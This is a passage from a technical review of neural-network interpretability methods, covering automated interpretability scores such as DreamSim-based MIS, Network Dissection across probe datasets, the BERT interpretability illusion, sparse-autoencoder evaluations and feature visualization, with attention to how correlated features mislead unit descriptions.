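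$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)$$

Here *q*⁺ is the query that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ the one that activates it weakly. The larger Δ₊ is compared with Δ₋, the easier the trial. A sigmoid function turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average over the 20 trials:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

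The constant α sets how strongly a given gap affects the program's probability. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it to make the scores cover about the same range as people's, using 5% of the units that people had already judged. They give its value as 0.16, but cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying the gap by 0.16 could never produce a probability above about 0.65. Since they report scores of 0.99, they must in effect have divided by 0.16.

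Take the trial with the parrot and the teapot, with invented similarities:

| Query | Average similarity to the nine birds | Average similarity to the bus, keyboard, soup and so on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Teapot | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The gap is 0.30 − (−0.08) = 0.38. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.4, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.91. If the other 19 trials gave the same probability, the unit would score 0.91.

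### How well the score predicts people

The researchers compared the score with the answers people gave in the study of nine networks. Two of the networks were tested in several settings, which made 14 conditions. Across these conditions, the average score and the average human result had a correlation of 0.98. People scored about 80% for all nine networks in the standard test, so much of this correlation probably comes from the harder versions of the test.

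The correlation across individual units was 0.80, close to the highest value to expect given the noise in the human results. The researchers simulated the noise in 30 answers per unit and estimated that ceiling at 0.82.

They also tried two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. These compared networks just as well as DreamSim, but their correlations across units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. DreamSim, the measure tuned most closely to human judgements of resemblance, thus best predicted how people did on each unit. This is what one would expect if people solve the task largely by matching pictures that look alike.

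Agreement with existing data could be partly luck, so Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions about units that nobody had tested. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then gave the usual test to 236 crowd workers, who did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The workers' results were close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85.

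Zimmermann and colleagues call this a causal experiment, but they intervened only on the choice of units. The experiment is good evidence that the score predicts how well people will do. It doesn't show whether people who do well have found the right feature, because nobody changed the features in the photographs.

### A survey of 70 million units

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They estimate that the scoring took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and that the same survey with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

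Average scores for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. In the networks whose units varied most, the scores formed two groups, one just above 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues regard the units in this group as mostly uninterpretable.

They also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over the training data. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

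Before training, when their weights were random, the units already scored above chance. Their top images suggested that they depended heavily on colour. A unit can therefore score above chance without having learned anything if its top images share an obvious property.

### What the score inherits

The score depends less on the unit than its name suggests. Let *v*(*x*) be DreamSim's list of numbers for image *x*, scaled to length one, and let *v̄*(*E*) be the average over a reference set. Cosine similarity is then a simple product of two lists, and the gap in each trial becomes

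$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \big(v(q^+) - v(q^-)\big)\cdot\big(\bar v(E^+) - \bar v(E^-)\big)$$

The unit's activations affect this score only by determining which photographs go into the trial. If a feather unit and a beak unit rank the same birds in the same order at the top, and the same buses and keyboards at the bottom, they get the same score.

A unit scores high when its top images resemble one another more than they resemble the bottom ones, and a shared category and background can produce that resemblance regardless of which feature the unit responds to. Using the training set makes this easier because each category has at least 732 photographs there, so all 200 of a unit's top images could be goldfinches on twigs. The validation set has 50 photographs per category, so goldfinches could make up at most a quarter of the 200. ImageNet's many dog breeds and occasional near-duplicates can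 raise scores in the same way.

The score can also be too low. Suppose a unit responds to a particular curve, and its top images show a banana, an archway, a hammock and a bicycle wheel. DreamSim compares whole pictures, and these have little in common overall. If the gap is only 0.04, the probability is 0.56, barely above chance, but people might notice the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues show four units that people understood better than the score predicted and four that they understood worse. Large disagreements can't be common, though, because the correlation is so close to its ceiling.

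The human test does not separate features that occur together, so the score's close agreement with people does not show that the score can separate them either.

Some of the survey's findings therefore have more than one possible explanation. For example, scores rise with a layer's depth, apart from a dip in the early layers and a drop at the very end. Deeper units may be easier to understand, but they also tend to respond to larger parts of objects, so their top images are more likely to come from one category. This alone would raise their scores.

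The problem becomes more serious if researchers use the score as a target. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that others will train networks to score well, but warn that such networks might still be hard to understand. Researchers already use scores of this kind to choose between ways of describing a layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an earlier index to compare single neurons with two kinds of learned direction. The first kind came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions scored better than neurons, and directions found by simply clustering the activations scored better still.

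Using the newer score, Zimmermann and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders helped little in a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer, the autoencoders raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. This gain could mean that they separated features that the neurons mixed, or that they merged features that occur together, as in the "bird" direction.

### Odd-one-out tests and clarity scores

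Later methods change the task or crop the images, but still start from the inputs that activate a unit most. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes two odd-one-out tests in which DreamSim or a similar program replaces the observer. One measures how consistent a single unit's top inputs are, and the other estimates how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. The paper is a conference abstract and reports no scores.

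The test across units measures whether units are redundant, which the Machine Interpretability Score does not. If every unit in a layer responded to goldfinches, the layer would have an excellent average score even though its units covered only one concept. But two units with the same top images would look redundant in the test across units even if one responded to feathers and the other to beaks.

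Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, raise a similar caution about their own measure of redundancy. A zebra's stripes look like a striped boarfish's, but a network that tells the two animals apart may treat their stripes very differently.

SemanticLens is a system for searching and describing the units of a network. It takes a unit's top photographs, usually 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops each to the region that contributed to the activation. A network such as CLIP turns the crops into lists of numbers, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. The unit's "clarity" is the average similarity over all pairs:

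$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

To detect polysemantic units, the system divides the crops into two clusters and measures how different the clusters are. This works only if both of the things the unit responds to appear in the crops. The unit that responds to skis and, less strongly, to dogs would look like a pure ski unit if all its top photographs showed skis.

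Dreyer and colleagues checked their measures against the judgements of more than 200 crowd workers and found correlations above 0.74. The computed measures were often better than the participants at finding the odd one out of three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues add that crowd workers are paid by the task and may rush.

Cropping removes some of the background that inflates whole-image scores, but it cannot separate features within the crop. In a ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that they describe as responding to palm trees. High clarity would mean that the unit's crops look alike, but would not show whether it responds to the fronds, the thin trunk or the outline of both against the sky.

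Results from the two methods also conflict on whether more accurate networks are easier to understand. Dreyer and colleagues found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable units, and that a more thoroughly trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard version. In the larger survey, more accurate networks had lower interpretability scores. Dreyer and colleagues studied only the layer just before the output and used cropped images, while the survey covered nearly all layers and used whole images. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so neither result supports a general claim about accurate networks.

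### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can describe what the top images have in common, which a similarity score cannot do. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this way in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied whether "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to inputs in much the same way in independently trained networks, become more selective as networks grow.

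For each neuron, the model received the 20 images that activated it most, with heatmaps showing where in each image the neuron was active. It had to decide whether a single visual feature explained all 20, and describe the feature. The share of neurons that the model judged to have a single feature rose with network size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among other neurons.

Dravid and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images to test how much the number matters. The model classified fewer neurons as having a single feature when it was given more images, as expected, since a theme is much easier to find in two images than in fifty. The percentages began to level off at around 20 images. The difference between Rosetta Neurons and the others stayed about the same throughout, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage on its own.

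They also tested whether the model could predict which images would activate a neuron. After showing it the neuron's top 20 images, they asked it to pick the activating images from ten new ones, shown without heatmaps. Five of these came next in the ranking, and five were drawn at random from the bottom half. Over five runs of 100 neurons each, the model classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it missed about 1.5 of the five activating images and wrongly picked about 0.5 of the other five.

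This shows that the model's judgements apply to new images as well as the first 20. But as in the human test, the activating images ranked just below the references, so a model that described a feather neuron as responding to "birds" would still do well.

Dravid and colleagues generated 50,000 images from ImageNet's category names instead of using photographs, because they needed to compare neurons in image generators with those in other networks. Using generated images probably does little to separate features, since an image generated from "goldfinch" will usually show the whole bird. The heatmaps may help more, though the highlighted area, like a crop, can still contain several features.

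Automated tests can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the unit, as happened with the covered photographs that people could judge without any references. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an example in language models. In the test, a model reads a description of a unit and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. A rule that counted the marks without using the description or the text was right 97% of the time, though it was given the number of marks in the non-matching examples. The models were right 84% of the time.

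When Chen removed this clue, the one original scorer available for retesting did no worse, so it had apparently not relied on the marks. Chen also did not show that any published ranking was wrong. But a score of 84% is hard to judge without knowing how well a rule can do without the explanation. For images, a comparable check would be a rule that uses only the ImageNet labels and picks the query whose category is closest to those of the strongly activating references. If it did as well as DreamSim on a unit's trials, the unit's score would be no evidence of anything more specific than a category.

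## What changes with another image set or another way of choosing from it

Most of these scores come from ImageNet photographs chosen in the same way. Researchers can test how much a unit's description depends on the photographs by keeping the network fixed and either using another image set or choosing photographs from ImageNet in a different way.

### Pictures with a label for every pixel

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images with much more detailed labels than ImageNet's. The researchers merged five existing collections into Broden, which has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

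The method runs all the pictures through a network and finds, for each unit, the activation that only 0.5% of the positions in its maps exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the area above this threshold. If *M*ₖ(*x*) is the marked area for unit *k* in picture *x*, and *L*꜀(*x*) is the area labelled with concept *c*, the unit's score for the concept is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

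The score is again intersection over union, now counted in pixels. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because marked and labelled areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels.

Because the score depends on location, it can separate some features that always occur together. A beak unit and a feather unit may have the same top photographs, but the beak unit is active on the head and the feather unit mostly on the body. The score still can't separate features that cover the same pixels in every picture.

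Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it responds to something Broden has no label for. They also asked crowd workers to judge the labels for units that people had been able to interpret. The workers accepted 37% of the method's labels in the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 71% in the last convolutional layer. They accepted 82% and 91% of the labels written by people for those layers. Even a reasonable label may be one of several that fit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that people labelled as responding to windows and the method labelled "chequered". Window panes often form a grid, so both labels fit many of the same pictures.

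### One network, two collections

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection twice to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures), both collections within Broden. For 123 neurons, both collections produced a label that passed the threshold.

About half of these 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 (49%) in their main text and 69 (56%) in the supplement. The table shows five of the 123, with scores in brackets.

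| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the first two pairs as the same or similar, although a runway and an airplane are different things that tend to appear together, like foliage and birds. A stricter count would show more disagreement.

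Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the neurons are polysemantic, which could let each collection bring out a different preference. They conclude that this does not explain the result, because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their labels.

The check is weaker than it looks, because the method always marks the top 0.5% of positions, whatever the pictures contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If dogs fill a fifth of each picture they appear in, they cover 0.1% of ADE20k's total area. Even for a neuron that responds most strongly to dogs, at least four fifths of the marked area must then fall on something else. If most of it falls on sofas, the neuron may well be labelled "sofa". If the dogs are small enough, the score for "dog" will drop below 0.04 even though the neuron prefers dogs. A neuron that responds to two things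 can therefore fail the check when one of them is rare in one collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared concept vectors, directions in a layer's activations that separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one vector from the ADE20k image collection and one from Pascal. Most of the vectors separated their concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Vectors fitted to two halves of one collection would also differ somewhat, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from changing the collection.

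The pictures also differ in ways the counts don't show. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The study makes this comparison for only one network, and the two datasets differ in their lists of labels as well as their pictures. Still, someone using only Pascal would have had no reason to doubt that neuron 239 responds to horses.

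### Resampling does not replace a second collection

Resampling a single image collection is an easier way to test stability. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new sets of images at random from the probe dataset, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed. They label the unit with each set and count how often each label comes up. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's.

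Yan and colleagues also work out how far a score can stray by chance. One of the scores they consider is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random picture without it. For *n* pictures, of which a share ρ contain the concept, this score is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. In ImageNet's validation set, birds make up 5.9% of the photographs and feather boas 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03 for birds and 0.19 for boas. The boas that could show whether a unit responds to feathers in general are also the photographs for which the score is least certain.

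The mathematics assumes that every picture is an independent draw from the same source. Feathers and beaks appear together about as often in a resampled ImageNet as in the original, so a unit that responds to feathers could get the label "beak" in all 100 rounds of resampling.

### The same neuron in questions, encyclopedias and novels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in BERT, a widely used language model. They looked at the sentences that most activate neurons in its last layer, using four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels.

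The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a clear but different interpretation in each collection. With the Quora questions, the neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a bag.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

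The researchers offer three explanations. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so their top sentences do too. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the highest-ranked ones are likely to share a theme. Third, people sometimes see patterns that are not there, and some annotators reported far more patterns than others.

The top sentences of two collections may also differ greatly in how strongly they activate the neuron. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all of the top ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. The weaker ten may then fail to show the neuron's preferred input because their collection doesn't contain it.

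Some patterns held in all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share in any single collection.

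Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets and suggest looking for the same illusion in images. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal is close to such a test, but it uses automatic labels rather than what people see in the top pictures.

### Random directions

As another control, the BERT study sometimes used a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer) in place of a neuron. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets, about as often as for real neurons.

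In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ranked images by their activation along random directions in a layer. They used handwritten digits with a small network and ImageNet's validation photographs with AlexNet. The top images for random directions seemed to share themes as clearly as those for single units, so the researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents. They judged the themes by eye from a few rows of images and did not collect ratings.

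Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave the network's output unchanged. But after the rotation, the method found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

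This is good evidence that single units are special, at least in that layer. Szegedy and colleagues may still have judged their images correctly, because the two studies measured different things. Photographs at the far end of a random direction can look alike because the layer places similar photographs close together, as BERT does with sentences. Network Dissection has a stricter test, in which the active area must match a labelled concept across the whole collection. It also counts each concept only once, so if many of the rotated directions had matched "sky", they would have added only one concept to the total.

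Similarity among nine photographs that a unit responds to is weak evidence that the unit is a meaningful part of the network. A useful control is to run the same test on random directions and see how much better the units do.

### Choosing from the whole range

Researchers can also keep ImageNet and change the rule for choosing exemplars. In the harder versions of the forced-choice test, only the queries came from further down the ranking, but references can come from there too. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) notes that Fong and Vedaldi recommended in 2018 that researchers show images from a range of quantiles so that extreme ones do not dominate.

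In the earlier example of feathers and foliage, with a correlation of 0.6, the top nine photographs nearly always have plenty of both. If a viewer instead sees nine randomly chosen photographs in order of activation, ordering them by foliage puts about 11 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, which a careful viewer could notice. This method works less well for features that are either present or absent. Few of ImageNet's categories have feathers, for example, so most of nine evenly spaced photographs would show none. Taking several photographs from the upper part of the activation range and a few from the rest would work better.

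Another option is to sort a unit's top images into groups and show some from each. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* does this to find starting points for synthetic images, but the groups are also informative. For a hidden unit, the method takes the 1,000 validation photographs that activate it most, which are 2% of the validation set, and uses the activations of the unit's layer to place similar photographs close together on a two-dimensional map. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. For the class "fishing reel", the groups included close-ups of reels, reels lying beside fish, and people fishing at sea.

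Rare cases are much easier to find in 1,000 photographs than in nine. If birds and boas activate the feather unit equally and fill its top 1,000, about 17 photographs will show boas. When an algorithm sorts the 1,000 into ten groups of about 100, the boas might form their own group, but a larger group could absorb them. Grouping doesn't help determine whether the unit responds to feathers or beaks. The algorithm also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the unit responds to only one thing.

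### Near misses and segmented regions

The most useful photographs for testing a description are often near misses, which resemble the top images but lack the supposed feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that such pictures can reveal a lot about concept probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, with 50 pictures containing each object and 50 without it. The probes were right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

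For each probe, the researchers then collected false positives, which are pictures the probe accepted even though they lacked the object. They trained a second probe on these instead of the real examples. The second probes had no labelled examples of the object, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy. A second probe for horses could detect them by recognising pastures.

The two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which the researchers take as a sign that the original probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object. Some of this similarity arises because they used the original probe to select the pictures for the second. The 74% is stronger evidence, since it measures how well a probe can do without learning the object itself.

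The same search would work for a unit. A researcher who believes that a unit responds to horses can look for pictures without horses that activate it strongly and pictures of horses that activate it weakly. A picture of an empty pasture that activates the unit strongly would be more informative than nine more pictures of horses. But the search needs labels for the supposed feature, and ImageNet has none for feathers or beaks.

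Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes on segmented regions, using masks that mark the object in each picture. They tested these and their other probes on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced. Only some of the probes could give different weights to different positions in the picture.

| Probe | Ordinary pictures | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 83% | 55% |
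| Segmented regions | 63% | 59% |
| Whole picture, all positions alike | 85% | 57% |
| Segmented regions, all positions alike | 73% | 61% |

Probes trained on whole pictures did little better than chance without the familiar background. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the unnatural look of the altered pictures. Segmentation made the probes less accurate on ordinary pictures but more reliable on altered ones, and it introduced its own bias. The top pictures for the ordinary "car" probe showed roads, buildings and vegetation along with cars, whereas those for the segmented probe showed shiny metal. Unlike the background, shiny metal is part of a car, but a probe that responds to it might also respond to other metal objects, such as kettles.

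### Tests on sparse autoencoders

Researchers now often study sparse autoencoder directions instead of single units, but many still interpret each direction by the images that activate it most. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, the top images for one direction all show a white throat and black eyes. Either feature, or both together, could activate it.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested such interpretations by having a language model predict activations. They divided each image into patches and had another model caption every patch. The language model received the captions and activations for five of a direction's top ten images and proposed an explanation. It then predicted the activation of every patch in the other five top images and in five random images. The score is the correlation between the predicted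 and actual activations.

The random images make this test stricter for some collections than for others. CUB, one of the three collections Chiaburu and colleagues used, contains only birds, so the explanation "bird" would not help the model tell the top images from the random ones. Predicting individual patches also makes the test stricter, because "beak" and "feathers" point to different parts of a bird if the patches are small enough.

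Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures of these directions' interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another. A researcher's choice of the best autoencoder could therefore easily depend on which measure they use.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a control much like the one with random directions, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The monosemanticity score, a common measure of similarity among the images that strongly activate a direction, barely differed between the three. A score based on how well directions match people's labels for the images was clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations.

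A direction can match the labels well without responding reliably to the labelled attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of bird pictures that differ in one labelled attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching directions responded to the change. Larger versions of one type of autoencoder mostly matched the labels better, but beyond a modest size their directions responded to the changes much less reliably. These directions apparently responded instead to things that accompany an attribute in the original photographs.

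### Familiar or independent pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to use a probe dataset similar to the data the network was trained on. As a rough check of similarity, they retrained the last layer of their scene network to reproduce its original predictions, using only pictures from one probe dataset. The retrained network matched the original predictions for 75.7% of the pictures with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise using several probe datasets.

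The two recommendations suit different questions. Pictures like the training data show what activates a unit under the conditions the network was trained in, and a description based on them should predict the unit's response to similar pictures. ImageNet is therefore a sensible choice for a network trained on it. But if the network learned to recognise cartons by their watermarks, cartons and watermarks will also appear together in these pictures, which may not show which of the two activates the unit.

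An independently collected image set tests whether a description of a unit still holds when the feature appears alongside different things. It is useful only if it separates the features that might explain the unit's response. Photographs of seabirds would help to show whether a unit responds to feathers or to foliage, but not whether it responds to feathers or to beaks, since seabirds have both. If the aim is to predict how a network will behave on images from wildlife cameras, the best probe dataset is pictures from those cameras, whether or not they resemble the training data.

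When two image sets give a unit different labels, a researcher can rank all the images together by activation. Neuron 384, for example, got the label "washer" from ADE20k and "bicycle" from Pascal. If bicycles fill the top of the combined ranking, "washer" may be only the closest match in ADE20k. If washing machines and bicycles both rank near the top, the neuron may respond to something they share, such as the round shape of the machine's door and the bicycle's wheels. Photographs of clocks and dinner plates could test this.

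## Images made to isolate a feature in a network

When a collection lacks a picture that researchers need for a test, such as a bird without feathers, they can make one. They can use an algorithm to adjust the pixels until a unit responds strongly, draw simple shapes with known properties, or use a generative model to produce or edit realistic pictures.

### Adjusting pixels to activate a unit

Feature visualization works because a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change a unit's activation. The list of these effects for all the pixels is the gradient. The program starts with random noise, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. In symbols,

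$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, and η is the step size. *R* is a regulariser that penalises unnatural-looking images, and λ sets its strength. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran a refined version of this procedure for 2,560 steps per image.

Without a regulariser, the procedure mostly produces noise and fine patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this also discourages genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest methods restrict the search to images that a separate model, trained on real pictures, can produce or scores as realistic. Their results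 look most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the separate model.

A single run gives one image, which may show only one of the things that activate the unit. Olah and colleagues therefore made several images together and rewarded them for being different. They summarised each image *m* in a table *G*ₘ, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions. They then added this diversity term to what the program maximises:

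$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\cos(G_m, G_n)$$

For one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet, the ordinary procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The unit's exemplars supported this, since they included a spoon with a texture and colour like a dog's coat. The diversity term can also mislead, because forcing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated things to them. Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example.

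### Why optimisation might separate causes from correlates

The main argument for feature visualization is that it could separate the causes of a unit's response from their correlates, because it follows the gradient. If the feather unit does not respond to beaks, adding a beak would not change its activation, so the procedure would not draw one. Ranking photographs also selects for correlated features, like the foliage in the earlier example, but an algorithm that starts from noise does not use those correlations.

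A unit that responds mostly to feathers may also respond a little to beaks, because beaks are strong evidence of a bird and training rewards a network for using such evidence. The finished image would then correctly show both, but it would not show how much each contributes to the unit's response, or whether either is enough without the other.

Beaks could also come from the regulariser. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum. At one end, images made with little or no regularisation avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to the pictures a network processes in use. Exemplars are at the other end, since choosing from a fixed collection restricts the search most tightly. The more a method does to make its images look natural, the more it depends on what natural images are like, including which features occur together. But less natural images also have a drawback,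 as people predict a unit's response to photographs less accurately from optimised images than from exemplars.

### Comparing optimised images with photographs inside the network

If an optimised image explains how a network processes photographs, the network should process the two in similar ways. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet's outputs, each of which corresponds to a known class. For ten randomly chosen classes, they recorded the activations in every layer and measured how similar they were for different images, using rank correlation. They then put the results on a common scale:

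$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

In this formula, ρ_vis is the average correlation between a class's feature visualizations and its photographs, ρ_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the visualizations resemble the class's photographs as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means the visualizations resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

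The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So in most layers, an image optimised for "cat" resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza did.

Optimised images look very unusual, so the result might only reflect unfamiliarity. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these collections were still processed much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were, so ordinary differences between collections do not explain the gap.

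The check can give an image a lower score because it isolates a feature. Two photographs of goldfinches share twigs and blurred leaves as well as plumage, so an image of plumage alone would score lower even if it showed exactly what the unit responds to. Missing backgrounds probably cannot explain scores close to 0, though, since plumage should still activate some of the same units in the middle layers.

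Geirhos and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization that showed realistic cows on grass would pass the check, although the unit does not respond to the cows. Exemplars always pass because they are photographs, and they could mislead a viewer about the cows in the same way.

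### What the most extreme images leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what an observer could conclude from a perfect visualization. Their observer knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and must predict the unit's activation for a new image. A guess halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The observer cannot even be sure whether the new activation will be closer to the highest value or the lowest.

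One of their proofs gives an example with two-pixel images, where each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel, and another outputs the darkness of the right pixel.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Unit that reads the left pixel | Unit that reads the right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | 0 | 0 |
| White | White | 1 | 0 |
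| Black | Black | 0 | 1 |

The image in the first row activates both units as much as possible, and the image in the second row activates both as little as possible. An observer who knows only these two rows cannot tell the units apart, although the units respond in opposite ways to the images in the other two. If a white left pixel stands for feathers and a black right pixel for a beak, the table describes the feather unit and the beak unit. Whole birds activate both units, buses activate neither, and feather boas activate only the feather unit.

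In practice, optimisation can reveal a little more than the proof allows for. The first unit ignores the right pixel, so repeated runs from different noise would leave that pixel at random values, and a researcher could see that it doesn't matter. The proofs also describe the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces units that mislead in this way. People also predict activations from visualisations better than chance. The proofs' reasoning applies to exemplars too, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points but behave very differently nearby.

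If simple functions are easier to predict, simpler units should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units by measuring how sharply the gradient changes direction as the optimisation begins. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less (a rank correlation of −0.36). The evidence is preliminary, because a second measure of simplicity, based on the whole course of the optimisation, was unrelated to how well people did.

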